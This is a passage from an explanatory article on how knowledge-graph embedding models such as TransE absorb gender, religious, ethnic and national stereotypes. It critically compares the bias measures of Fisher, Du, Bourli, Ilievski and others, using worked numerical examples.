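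Other facts can outweigh gender. A third number could represent ties to finance, with 0.5 for "banker", 0 for "nurse", and 0.7 for both the man and the woman, who have studied finance. This adds 0.35 to each person's score for "banker". The woman now scores 0.79 for "banker" and 0.76 for "nurse", so the model narrowly guesses "banker", which is right if that is her job. The man scores 1.11 and 0.44. If their ties to finance were slightly weaker, at 0.6, the model would go back to ranking "nurse" first for her but would still rank "banker" well ahead for him, so she needs more evidence than he does for the model to guess "banker".

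### Other score functions

Later models change the formula or the way the vectors arise:

- DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies the three vectors number by number and adds up the products, so each relation can give every dimension its own weight.
- ComplEx, from Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, uses complex numbers so that the score can change when subject and object trade places, whereas DistMult can't tell "A is the parent of B" from "B is the parent of A".
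- Graph neural networks, such as the one that Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017) describe in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, compute a person's vector from those of the neighbouring points in the graph and then apply a score function, in their case DistMult.

DistMult would give the man and the woman in the example identical scores if "occupation" gave the gender dimension a weight of zero, but training will not produce that weight as long as gender helps to predict occupations. In a graph neural network, "male" is one of a man's neighbours, so it directly affects his vector.

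Researchers still use these models. In *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025), Das, Karnam and colleagues tested TransE, DistMult and two newer methods, one of them a graph neural network. They found that occupation predictions depended on gender with all four.

### Why deleting the gender triples is not enough

If the trouble starts with triples such as (person, gender, male), an obvious response is to delete them before training. Fisher and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their 2020 paper, on a part of Freebase with about 15,000 entities. They removed every triple that stated a person's gender, religion, ethnicity or nationality, trained TransE on the rest, and then trained a probe to recover the missing attributes from the vectors. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

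| Attribute | Always the most frequent value | Probe, sensitive triples removed | Probe, all triples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76.7 | 85.3 | 99.0 |
| Religion | 29.2 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| Ethnicity | 14.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 |
| Nationality | 59.4 | 69.0 | 79.9 |

Deletion removed about 61% of the probe's advantage over the simple guess for gender, but only 29% for ethnicity.

The two-dimensional example suggests why. Without "male" and "female", the graph still contains women's colleges, women's football teams and prizes for actresses. People connected to one of these are more likely to be connected to another, and also to "nurse". Putting them all on the same side still makes the model's guesses more accurate, so the gender dimension remains, but without a label. Nationality is even easier to infer from other facts. Yang and colleagues extracted general rules from the relation vectors of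 their trained models, including the rule that a person born in a city has the nationality of that city's country. The rule has exceptions, but it works without any nationality triples.

Fisher and colleagues did not investigate the cause in detail, but they think correlated facts are responsible. They suggest the model may infer nationality from the languages a person speaks and gender from the person's profession. If profession is the main clue to gender, deletion may work better than the table implies for people whose profession is unknown, and those are the people whose occupation the model has to guess. In the appendix, they also measure only what the vectors contain, not how much the guesses about occupation changed.

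Wikidata doesn't list a religion for most people, so a model has the same information about them as it would if someone had deleted that fact. Religion can influence a guess about their occupation only through other facts.

Other experiments also suggest that deletion is not enough, though none is conclusive. In *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020) studied Americans in DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia. They report that the vectors still captured gender after they removed the gender relations. They used TransH and TransD, variants of TransE that transform a person's vector differently for each relation, so the problem is not limited to models that leave the vector unchanged. A classifier recovered gender 67–68% of the time, where they treat 50% as chance, and did better for people with more links in the graph. But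 the paper does not make clear whether that figure comes from the data without gender relations.

In *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues (2026) hid the genres of some films in part of Freebase and tried to recover them from the pattern of the remaining links. Their top guess was right for 74% of 563 films, but their method could learn from the 70% of films whose genres were still visible. It failed completely on a relation with only 122 triples, and they did not test gender.

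Even a model's answers to harmless questions may reveal a person's gender. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Hayder (2026) inferred people's gender correctly about 70% of the time using only the films an embedding model had recommended to them. Hayder compares this with 50% for a random guess, but if most of the users were men, always answering "male" would also have beaten 50%.

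## How is a stereotype in such a model measured?

A probe can detect gender in a person's vector, but it can't show which occupations the model associates with men and which with women. A bias score measures how strongly the model associates each occupation with one group rather than another. Researchers have proposed several such scores since 2019, mostly for TransE, with each new one meant to fix a fault in an earlier one.

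### Comparing two people

An obvious start is to take a man and a woman with much in common and compare the scores the model gives them. In their 2019 paper, Fisher and colleagues did this with Barack and Michelle Obama, using TransE vectors trained on Wikidata. For each occupation p they calculated

b(p) = score(Barack Obama, occupation, p) − score(Michelle Obama, occupation, p)

A high value marks p as male and a low value marks it as female.

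The results made little sense. Lawyer ranked as the most female occupation, although 91% of the lawyers in Wikidata were men. Military commander was among the 20 most female, although Wikidata then had 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. The 20 most male included supervillain and ballet dancer, but Wikidata had more female than male ballet dancers.

In the dot-product version of TransE, b(p) equals (Barack − Michelle) · p. The two vectors differ in everything the model learned from the two people's records, and gender is only a small part of that. Another couple differs in other ways, and when Fisher and colleagues repeated the comparison with Donald and Melania Trump, only three of the 20 most male occupations and one of the 20 most female were the same. Melania Trump's list included "Slovenist", a scholar of Slovene, presumably because she comes from Slovenia.

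Averaging over many couples would remove such accidents, but Fisher and colleagues point out that the average would also reflect who actually holds each occupation. Many more men than women in Wikidata are military commanders, and a good model gives those men a high score for that occupation. The average man would therefore score higher than the average woman even if the model had memorised everyone's occupation and ignored gender. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know whether the model rates an occupation as more likely for someone "purely on the basis of their gender".

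They also decided against borrowing a measure from research on word embeddings. The best-known one, the Word Embedding Association Test, checks whether the vector of a word such as "engineer" lies closer to a set of male words or a set of female words. But a knowledge-base model applies the relation "occupation" before it compares a person with an occupation, so a person's vector that started out closer to "nurse" may end up closer to "doctor".

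### Nudging a person towards "male"

Fisher and colleagues therefore keep the person and change only the gender. They start with the difference between two scores, which is high if the model takes the person for a man:

m = score(person, gender, male) − score(person, gender, female)

They then move the person's vector a small step in the direction that raises m fastest:

person′ = person + α · ∂m/∂person

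The last term is the gradient, a list of how strongly m responds to each of the person's numbers, and α sets the size of the step. Fisher and colleagues used 0.01 throughout. The person is now "more male", as they put it, by the model's own standard. Next they check how the score of each occupation has changed:

change(p) = score(person′, occupation, p) − score(person, occupation, p)

The bias score B(p) is the average of this change over all the people in the knowledge base. A positive score means the model associates the occupation with men. To list the occupations most associated with women, Fisher and colleagues swap "male" and "female" and repeat the calculation.

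We can try this on the two-dimensional example, in which "male" is at (1, 0), "female" at (−1, 0), "banker" at (0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" at (−0.8, 0.6). The gradient is male − female = (2, 0), so with α = 0.1 a person moves by (0.2, 0):

| | Banker, before | Banker, after | Nurse, before | Nurse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, from (0.2, 0) to (0.4, 0) | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Woman, from (−0.2, 0) to (0, 0) | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

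"Banker" gains 0.16 for both people and "nurse" loses 0.16, so these are the two bias scores.

The method works on already trained vectors, without changing the data or the training. It can also include people whose gender is missing from the knowledge base.

### When averaging over everyone adds nothing

The man and the woman gained the same amount because dot-product TransE allows nothing else. Written out, the first formula is

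m = (person + gender) · male − (person + gender) · female = (person + gender) · (male − female)

Its gradient with respect to the person is male − female, which doesn't depend on who the person is. Everyone moves the same distance in the same direction. The relation "occupation" appears in the score both before and after the step, so it cancels, which leaves

change(p) = (person′ − person) · p = α (male − female) · p

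The formula no longer includes the person, so an average over millions of people is the same as the result for any one of them, and we can calculate it from just three vectors. With this version of TransE, the choice of people therefore cannot affect the result, although Fisher and colleagues count it as a strength that their average covers everyone and so doesn't depend on that choice.

In *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Bourli (2021) proposed a simpler measure that uses those three vectors. She takes the direction from "male" to "female" and measures how far each occupation's vector extends along it. In the dot-product version, her measure differs from that of Fisher and colleagues only in sign and by a constant factor, so the two rank the occupations identically. Bourli presents hers as an improvement, partly because it is much faster and partly because she thinks it reflects how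 popular an occupation is and the older score does not. The second advantage can't exist in the dot-product version, but her own vectors came from a version of TransE that uses distances, where the two measures can differ.

With squared distance, the person does affect the result, but only in a limited way. Suppose the score is minus the squared distance between person + occupation and the answer. The gradient is then 2(male − female), so α = 0.1 moves everyone by (0.4, 0), and the scores change as follows:

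| | Change for banker | Change for nurse | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, man or woman | +0.16 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| Squared distance, man | +0.32 | −0.96 | 1.28 |
| Squared distance, woman | +0.64 | −0.64 | 1.28 |

The man and the woman now get different changes, but the gap between "banker" and "nurse" is the same for both. In general, each person adds the same amount to the change for every occupation, so averaging over people cannot alter the ranking of occupations. But it can shift all the averages by the same amount, so an occupation with no lean may not average zero. In this example, an occupation with no lean, at (0, 0.6), would get an average change of −0.16, and it would be a mistake to read that negative number as "female".

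DistMult and ComplEx also behave like the dot product. Their scores are sums of products in which each of the person's numbers appears once, so the nudge again has the same effect on everyone. For DistMult it is

change(p) = α Σ genderᵢ × (maleᵢ − femaleᵢ) × occupationᵢ × pᵢ

Here "gender" and "occupation" are the vectors of the two relations. A dimension counts only if both relations give it weight.

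Averaging does matter for a version of TransE that adds up the absolute differences between the numbers. Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) used that version in *Diversity matters* when they applied the score to people from 13 countries and regions. In this version, a nudge towards "male" brings a person closer to "banker" only if the person isn't already past it. If "banker" is at 0.8 on the gender dimension and a person is at 0.9, the same nudge lowers the score. The bias score therefore depends on how many people are on each side of "banker".

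Even in the simplest case, the nudge may not isolate gender as cleanly as Fisher and colleagues hoped. Training pulls the vector for "male" towards the vectors of millions of men, which also reflect those men's ties to armies, football clubs and seminaries. The direction from "female" to "male" may therefore include other features that are more common in men's records than in women's, and a nudge along it would move a person towards those features too.

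### Bankers, priests and nurses

With this method, military commander moves from the female list to second place on the male one. Here are some of the scores that Fisher and colleagues report for TransE on Wikidata, with the number of people in each occupation:

| Occupation | Tied to | Bias score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military commander | men | 0.128 | 1,077 | 0 |
| Banker | men | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
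| Engineer | men | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| Priest | men | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
| Nun | women | 0.174 | 8 | 1,754 |
| Homekeeper | women | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
| Activist | women | 0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 |
| Nurse | women | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |
| Fashion model | women | 0.098 | 17 | 1,670 |

Most occupations score as male or female in line with the counts, but the scores rank them in a different order. "Banker" is tied to men more strongly than "priest" is, although women are 4% of the bankers and 1% of the priests. "Activist" is tied to women more strongly than "fashion model" is, although women are 61% of the activists and 99% of the fashion models. Fisher and colleagues say the many connections in the graph make the reason hard to find. They left out occupations with fewer than 20 people, whose vectors are unreliable.

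At least five of the 20 occupations most associated with women, including abbess, princess and queen consort, are titles that only women hold. The score does not distinguish occupations that are female by definition, such as "nun", from those that are stereotyped as female, such as "nurse". Fisher and colleagues think many users would want "banker", "engineer" and "nurse" to be neutral, but they do not list which occupations should be and leave that choice to the model's users.

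The scores are proportional to α, so doubling the step would double every number in the table. A score of 0.121 is therefore not a probability, and it has no natural unit. For TransE, only the ranking is independent of α, although Fisher and colleagues write that the whole result is. We can convert the scores into probabilities with the formula from training, in which a probability is proportional to exp(score). The standard nudge raises "banker" by 0.121 and lowers "nurse" by 0.108, so the score of "banker" rises by 0.229 relative to "nurse". Since exp(0.229) = 1.26, the nudge makes "banker" 26% more probable relative to "nurse". We still can't tell how much a real man's gender affects the guess about him, because we don't know how many such nudges separate a typical man's vector from a typical woman's.

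The lack of a unit also makes it hard to compare models. On a part of Freebase, "nurse" scored 0.152 with ComplEx and 0.075 with TransE. ComplEx is not necessarily twice as biased, since its vectors may be longer. Kraft and Usbeck cite later work that found the score does not compare well across different kinds of model, and they recommend using it only within one kind. Rankings avoid this problem, though Das and colleagues found that the top of the list also depends heavily on the model.

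### Nuns and painters

"Nun" is the most female occupation in Wikidata by this score. But Wikidata had only 1,754 women who were nuns and 16,514 who were painters, so if all we know about someone listed there is that she is a woman, "painter" is a far better guess than "nun".

The score measures a change, so it doesn't depend on how common an occupation is. In dot-product TransE, the nudge doesn't affect the part of an occupation's score that works like a base rate, so that part cancels and only the effect of gender remains. Wikidata had 87,371 male painters, and women made up 16% of painters but about 22% of all people with a stated gender. If anything, "painter" should lean slightly towards men. Only eight men were nuns, so a woman in Wikidata was more than 700 times as likely as a man to be a nun, but only about two thirds as likely to be a painter.

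The score identifies traits that are more common in a group than in other groups, even if most of its members don't have them. The stereotypes that Floridians are old and that the Irish have red hair rest on the same kind of comparison.

Other measures give more weight to common occupations. Bourli compares several that use only the counts in the knowledge base. Suppose Aₒ of the A men have occupation o, and Bₒ of the B women. What she calls the equal number approach asks whether as many men as women have the occupation:

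(Aₒ − Bₒ) / (Aₒ + Bₒ)

Her equal opportunity approach asks whether a man and a woman are equally likely to have it. One can express the answer as a difference or as a ratio:

Aₒ/A − Bₒ/B or (Aₒ/A) / (Bₒ/B)

The choice makes a large difference. In one part of Freebase, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, counted 13,155 women and 17,260 men who were singers, and 466 women and 36 men who were nurses. Suppose this part held 200,000 women and 600,000 men, which is close to the usual proportion:

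| | Share of women | Share of men | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | 6.58% | 2.88% | 3.70 points | 2.3 |
| Nurse | 0.233% | 0.006% | 0.23 points | 39 |

"Singer" is 16 times as female as "nurse" when measured by the difference, but "nurse" is 17 times as female as "singer" when measured by the ratio. "Singer" is a male occupation under the equal number approach.

Das and colleagues used the difference to measure bias in the Wikidata records. In almost all the countries they studied, the top female occupations were common ones such as actor, writer, singer and model, and the top male ones included footballer and politician. Nuns are too few to rank high on such a list. Fisher and colleagues' score behaves more like the ratio, because adding a fixed amount to a score multiplies exp(score), and so the odds, by a fixed factor. When the two lists disagree, Das and colleagues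 conclude that the model has altered the bias in the data, but some of the disagreement is bound to come from comparing a difference with what is effectively a ratio.

### Religion, ethnicity and nationality

The same method works for any pair of values. With "Catholic" and "Islam" in place of "male" and "female", most of the top occupations on both sides are religious by definition. "Catholic priest" has a score of 0.361, with 26,860 Catholics and no Muslims, and "imam" has 0.207, with 173 Muslims and no Catholics. "Human rights activist" (0.125; 59 Muslims and 42 Catholics) and "terrorist" (0.066; 37 Muslims and one Catholic) are further down the Muslim list. The score for "terrorist" is based on 38 people for whom editors had entered both that label and a religion. On the Freebase data, "warlord" was the occupation most strongly tied to Muslims.

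For ethnicity, Fisher and colleagues compared "Jewish" with "African American". "Economist" (0.104) and "entrepreneur" (0.108) leaned towards Jewish people. On the Freebase data, so did "banker", which matches an old antisemitic stereotype. The African American list included "American football player", "rapper" and "civil rights advocate".

"Publisher" also leaned towards Jewish people, with a score of 0.122, although Wikidata had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. Fisher and colleagues call this an extreme case and say it shows that their method can find biases that a simple count would miss. But they also report that Wikidata listed 1,588 people as Jewish and 16,280 as African American. About 1% of the Jewish people were therefore publishers, roughly nine times the share among African Americans (0.11%). The equal opportunity approach would find this association, although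 the equal number approach would miss it.

"Restaurateur" is harder to explain. There were 21 African American restaurateurs and one Jewish restaurateur, so the occupation was about twice as common among African Americans relative to group size, yet it scored 0.089 on the Jewish side. The ranking is also odd, because "theatre director" scored 0.190 and "translator" only 0.112, even though translators were about 240 times as common among the Jewish people as among the African Americans and theatre directors only three times. With so few people in each occupation, I would not read much into the ranking.

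For nationality, they compared the United Kingdom with the United States. "Civil servant" (0.100) and "stand-up comedian" (0.095) scored highest on the British list, and "professional wrestler" (0.132; 1,790 Americans and 150 Britons) scored highest on the American one. "Life peer", a member of the House of Lords, scored 0.081 on the British list. The paper's table lists 1 British life peer and 37 American ones, so its two columns of counts must be swapped.

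### Prediction errors and a change of gender

In dot-product TransE, the score of Fisher and colleagues gives one number per occupation and can't tell us whether gender matters more for one banker than for another. It also changes a person's vector after training has finished, and Du and colleagues object that real training might never produce such a vector. They propose two measures based on the model's errors instead, and tested them on TransE vectors of 200 numbers trained on a part of Freebase. The error for a person with occupation o is the squared distance that the model tries to make small:

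error(person, o) = ‖person + occupation − o‖²

The first measure is group bias, the gap between women and men who actually have the occupation:

group bias(o) = average error for the women in o − average error for the men in o

If it is positive, the occupation fits the men better than the women, and Du and colleagues call it biased towards men. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the man and the woman are both bankers. His error is 0.52 and hers is 1.16, so the group bias of "banker" is 0.64. These are some of their results:

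| Occupation | Group bias | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 0.087 | 3,110 | 78 |
| Engineer | 0.063 | 3,761 | 113 |
| Singer | 0.015 | 17,260 | 13,155 |
| Animator | −0.017 | 1,342 | 235 |
| Model | −0.031 | 1,595 | 5,876 |
| Nurse | −0.098 | 36 | 466 |

Most of these follow the counts, but "animator" comes out as slightly female, although there were nearly six men for every woman.

Group bias compares real women with real men, who may differ in much besides gender, as the Obamas do. Suppose we add a third number to the example, for ties to finance, and "banker" has 0.5. The woman also has 0.5, so her error remains 1.16. The man has −0.4 because the other facts in his record point away from finance, so his error rises to 1.33. The group bias is now −0.17, and "banker" looks like a female occupation although nothing about gender has changed. Something similar may have happened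 with the animators.

Du and colleagues therefore add a second measure, individual bias. It asks how well the model would predict one person's occupation if the knowledge base listed that person as a woman, compared with a man, and everything else in the data stayed the same:

individual bias = error if listed as female − error if listed as male

A positive value again means a bias towards men. Calculating it exactly would require changing a single triple and retraining the whole model for each person. Training took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so the 3,874 engineers alone would have taken 108 days.

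They avoid this with an influence function, a statistical tool that estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples were different. The estimate depends on how hard the example pulls on the vector and how firmly the other examples hold the vector in place. When the person's gender changes from male to female, the person's vector shifts by approximately

2 (female − male) / (k |G|)

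where |G| is the number of triples in the knowledge base and k depends on how many links the person has. Multiplying this shift by the slope of the error, which is 2(person + occupation − o), gives the closed form:

individual bias ≈ −4 / (k |G|) · (person + occupation − o) · (male − female)

The second-to-last bracket is the error vector that remains after training. The bias is positive if "banker" lies further towards "male" than person + occupation does. In the example, the bias is 4.8/(k|G|) for the man and 8/(k|G|) for the woman, who is further from "banker" on the gender dimension. When Fisher and colleagues' nudge is applied to squared distance, it depends on the same product of vectors but isn't divided by k.

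Du and colleagues show that k is the number of the person's links minus the average number for everything in the knowledge base. For someone with thousands of links, one fact about gender makes little difference, and the individual bias is close to zero. When they compared the two measures for journalists, the results mostly agreed, but many people had a clear bias by the older measure and almost none by the new one. Du and colleagues think the older measure overestimates the bias for people with many links.

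For people with fewer links than average, k is negative and the formula breaks down. Du and colleagues add a constant to keep k positive, so for people with the fewest links, the size of the bias depends partly on that constant. They say that most people in their data have hundreds or thousands of links, but the people whose occupation a model has to guess often have few. They also retrained the model to check their approximation. It worked well for estimating how removing hundreds or thousands of triples affects group bias, but they did not test it for a change in one person's gender.

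Individual bias measures the effect of changing one triple, the one that gives a person's gender. Du and colleagues argue that this makes it a measure of cause, since nothing else in the data changes. But a woman whose gender is changed to male keeps all her other links, and the deletion experiment showed that a model can recover much of the information about a person's gender from those. A low individual bias may therefore mean that the model hardly uses gender, or that it infers gender from the person's other links.

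Individual biases were similar for most people in a given occupation. Engineers and lawyers leaned towards men, and models and actors towards women. Across occupations, the correlation between the average individual bias and the group bias was only about 0.27. It rose to 0.50 when Du and colleagues averaged the values for women and men separately and added the two averages. A plain average mostly reflects whichever sex dominates the occupation. If 24 of 25 bankers are men, for example, the one woman's value hardly affects the average. Group bias gives the two sexes equal weight, but it also includes other differences between them, which may be why the correlation is still only moderate.

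Du and colleagues also compared their measures with the American census, a check that Kraft and Usbeck found in none of the other work they surveyed. Most researchers accept a measure if its results look like familiar stereotypes. Because of this, Kraft and Usbeck write, nobody has established what counts as a strong bias or how to tell a weak one from random variation.

### Two values at a time

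All these measures compare one value with one other. This is a serious restriction for nationality, which has hundreds of values. "Canadian football player" is third on the American list of Fisher and colleagues, with a score of 0.106, because Wikidata had 2,163 Americans and only one Briton in that occupation. A comparison with Canada would presumably give a different answer. In dot-product TransE, the scores for different pairs are connected by simple addition:

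B(US against UK) = B(US against Canada) + B(Canada against UK)

This holds because the vector for Canada cancels out. A high score for the United States against the United Kingdom may therefore come mostly from what distinguishes the United Kingdom from other countries.

Fisher and colleagues suggest comparing one nationality with all the others by replacing the score for the second nationality with the average score for the rest. The result then depends on which nationalities are included and how they are weighted. A plain average would give a country with ten people in the data as much influence as one with 100,000, and the vectors for small countries are unreliable. For clarity, they compared only pairs.

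A person can also have several nationalities or ethnicities, or none on record. This rules out group bias, which requires sorting people into two groups, but the nudge still works because it needs only the vectors of the two values.

For gender, the measures depend on what editors have entered. All the studies that Kraft and Usbeck reviewed treated gender as either male or female, and the Freebase data that Du and colleagues used recorded only those two values. Wikidata has other values, but fewer than 1% of its people have one, and about 10% have no gender listed. *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* (Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo, 2023), which measures bias in a model's predictions rather than in its vectors, left out non-binary people because there were too few to analyse. The formula for the nudge would produce a number for "non-binary" even if its vector came from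 a handful of people. The paper also notes that Wikidata uses the same entry, "male" or "female", for a person's sex and for their gender, so a bias score calculated from these records can't separate the two.

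## Do the learned expectations match what people expect, and what is true of the population?

Bias scores don't show whether people connect the same occupations with the same groups, or whether the connection exists outside the knowledge base. Ilievski and colleagues studied the first question by comparing their profiles with the guesses of paid online workers. Du and colleagues studied the second by comparing bias scores with American census data.

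### Fifteen guesses about each stranger

Ilievski and colleagues gave workers in the United States 305 incomplete descriptions of American citizens and asked them to guess the missing facts. Fifteen workers judged each description. There were ten facets, this time including occupation. For each facet, workers chose from at most ten values, the most common among Americans in Wikidata, or answered "None of the above" or "I can not decide".

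The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The workers averaged 0.203, while researchers who collect labels usually want at least 0.67. Ilievski and colleagues are not surprised by the low agreement, because a guess about a stranger has no correct answer and people draw on their own experience. Agreement tended to rise when a description contained more facts.

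A low alpha doesn't always mean opinions are divided. If nearly every worker answered "Christian" for nearly every person, alpha would be close to zero despite the consensus. Ilievski and colleagues also report the average entropy of the workers' answers, but those figures are hard to interpret. They are below 0.1 for every facet, which would mean the 15 workers almost always agreed, even on political party, where the data are evenly split.

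Ilievski and colleagues pooled the 15 answers to each question to get probabilities. They counted "I can not decide" as an equal fraction of a vote for every value, so a worker who declined to stereotype looks the same as one who thought all the values were equally likely.

### Comparing two sets of probabilities

The measure they used for the comparison is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Call the workers' probabilities P, the model's probabilities Q, and the average of the two M. The divergence is the amount by which M is more spread out than P and Q are themselves:

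JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

H is the entropy. The divergence ranges from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when they have no value in common (with logarithms to base 2).

In the made-up party table, 75% of the speakers of X belong to party A. Suppose that 12 of 15 workers guess A for a speaker of X and three guess B, so that P is 80% A and 20% B:

| Prediction | A | B | Divergence from the workers |
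|---|---|---|---|
| The share among speakers of X | 75% | 25% | 0.003 |
| The base rate | 55% | 45% | 0.05 |
| Only A | 100% | 0% | 0.11 |
| Only B | 0% | 100% | 0.61 |

"Only A" does worse than the base rate, although most of the workers chose A, because it gives no probability to the answers of the three who didn't. Ilievski and colleagues do not say whether their most-frequent-value method also puts all its probability on one value. If it does, part of the other methods' lead comes from spreading probability over several values.

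Fifteen votes are also a small sample. If 75% of all possible workers would choose A, a model that predicted 75% would still score about 0.01 on average, because the vote share varies with which 15 workers answer.

### Where the autoencoder resembles people

These are the divergences for all ten facets, where lower is closer to the workers:

| Facet | Most frequent value | Naive Bayes | Autoencoder |
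|---|---|---|---|
| Place of death | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Work location | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Place of birth | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Place of education | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Occupation | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Lifespan | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Political party | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Century of birth | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Religion | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Gender | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

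The autoencoder does much better than the most-frequent-value baseline on place of death, but it is at most slightly better than naive Bayes on any facet. Averaged over the ten facets, the divergence is 0.28 for the most-frequent-value baseline, 0.17 for naive Bayes and 0.16 for the autoencoder. About nine tenths of the autoencoder's improvement over the baseline therefore comes from using a person's other facets, which naive Bayes also does. The two methods tie on gender, party, lifespan and century of birth. Ilievski and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of the gaps of about 0.02 may be due to chance.

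The biggest gains are on places. A worker who reads that someone studied and worked in Chicago will probably guess that the person died there, and so will a model, but this guess has little to do with social stereotypes. On religion, the most frequent value is slightly closer to the workers' guesses than the autoencoder's predictions are, presumably because most workers guessed the same religion whatever else they knew about the person. The autoencoder's predictions are furthest from people's guesses on occupation, the focus of most research on bias in these models.

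Ilievski and colleagues (2020) count these results as support for the hypothesis that profiles correspond to human expectations. The results show that the autoencoder is usually closer to people's expectations than the simple methods are. To judge whether it is close in absolute terms, we would need to know how much one group of workers differs from another on the same descriptions, which Ilievski and colleagues do not report.

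They also doubt that a model trained on facts will ever equal people at this task, because some human expectations are "culturally projected" and don't match recorded facts. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The remaining gap could also come from the small number of votes, from sparse training data, or from workers picturing ordinary Americans when most of the Americans in Wikidata are public figures. A value that workers choose more often than either Wikidata or the census justifies would be evidence of a cultural expectation. The published figures give the size of the gap for each facet but not the values behind it.

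### How people exaggerate real differences

Bordalo and colleagues have a more specific account of how human expectations depart from the facts. Their theory, that people give too much weight to whatever sets a group apart, starts from a ratio:

R = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

In one version of the theory, people multiply the true share by R raised to a power θ, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%:

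believed share = true share × R^θ / sum of the same product over all the possible values

If θ is 0, the belief is accurate. The larger it is, the more people exaggerate. The census figures for Florida in Bordalo and colleagues give the following beliefs for two values of θ, chosen here only for illustration:

| Age | Florida | United States | R | Belief if θ = 1 | Belief if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
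| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 36.0% |

With θ = 3, someone would believe that the elderly are the largest of the four groups, when they are the smallest. The belief still has what psychologists call a kernel of truth, because it exaggerates a real difference.

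In one of their experiments, 301 participants looked for 15 seconds at cartoons of 25 girls and 25 boys in coloured T-shirts. Thirteen of the girls wore purple and 12 wore green. In the first condition, the boys wore the same mix of colours. In the second, the boys wore blue instead of green, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. The share of answers that wrongly named the less common colour as the more common one was 35% in the first condition and 46% in the second. There was actually one more purple shirt than shirts of the other colour. On average, participants in the first condition thought there were 0.54 more purple shirts, and those in the second thought there were 0.72 fewer.

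The effect varied a good deal, but it went in the predicted direction in five of the six samples in which Bordalo and colleagues used such designs. They also found that Americans exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans in the way the theory predicts. They describe the evidence on beliefs about race and gender as mixed: many studies found roughly accurate beliefs, while others found that people overestimate or underestimate the real differences.

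### Why a model need not exaggerate

Nothing in the autoencoder's training corresponds to R. Its loss on the records of Floridians is lowest when it gives the oldest group a probability of 17.4%, regardless of the ages of other Americans. A model that has learned the frequencies well should therefore expect a larger share of old people in Florida than elsewhere, but it should not overestimate that share.

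Choosing the single most probable value also exaggerates, but it favors the most common group rather than the most distinctive one. For a Floridian, the most common age group is 20–44, while the most distinctive is 65 and over. A model that used only the most probable value would therefore miss the stereotype that Floridians are old.

A real network may not reach the ideal, because it uses the same weights for Floridians and for everyone else. If its training data includes few Floridians, the records of other Americans will probably pull its estimate for Floridians towards the national average, so it would understate how much they differ from that average. The argument is also weaker for the original TransE, whose margin-based training doesn't push the scores towards any particular probabilities.

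The formula suggests a direct test. Taking logarithms gives

log(model's share / true share) = θ log R + constant

A researcher could calculate both logarithms for every value of a facet, taking the true shares from records not used to train the model, and fit a line whose slope estimates θ. A slope of zero would mean that the model doesn't exaggerate distinctive traits, a positive slope that it exaggerates them, as people are thought to do, and a negative slope that it understates them. The same calculation would work for the 15 workers' guesses.

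The T-shirt experiment could also be adapted by training one model on a knowledge base and another on the same knowledge base with only the men's occupations changed. If the predictions for women shifted towards whatever now set them apart from the men, they would depend on the comparison group, as human beliefs seem to. Top-1 accuracy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the two measures that Ilievski and colleagues report, can't detect this dependence.

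Bias scores should be interpreted carefully for a related reason. Bordalo and colleagues think that when people are asked about the distribution of hair colour among the Irish, they answer the easier question of which hair colour distinguishes the Irish. Someone who took the high score of "nun" to mean that the model rates women as likely to be nuns would make the same substitution.

### Bias scores and the census

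Du and colleagues wanted to know whether their bias measures reflect anything outside the knowledge base. They took the proportions of men and women in each occupation from 2018 US census data, expressed them as log proportions, and matched the census's occupations by hand with those in Freebase. They then calculated the correlation with each measure, again averaging the values for individual people in two ways:

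| Measure | Everyone together | Women and men separately |
|---|---|---|
| The nudge of Fisher and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Individual bias | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Group bias | not applicable | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.67 means that a straight line fitted to the census figures accounts for 45% of the variation in the scores, and one of 0.59 means 35%. Du and colleagues do not state how many occupations they matched, but their correlations and p-values imply a little under 40. With so few occupations, the true correlation for group bias could plausibly be from about 0.44 to 0.81, so the table doesn't establish that group bias is the best of the three.

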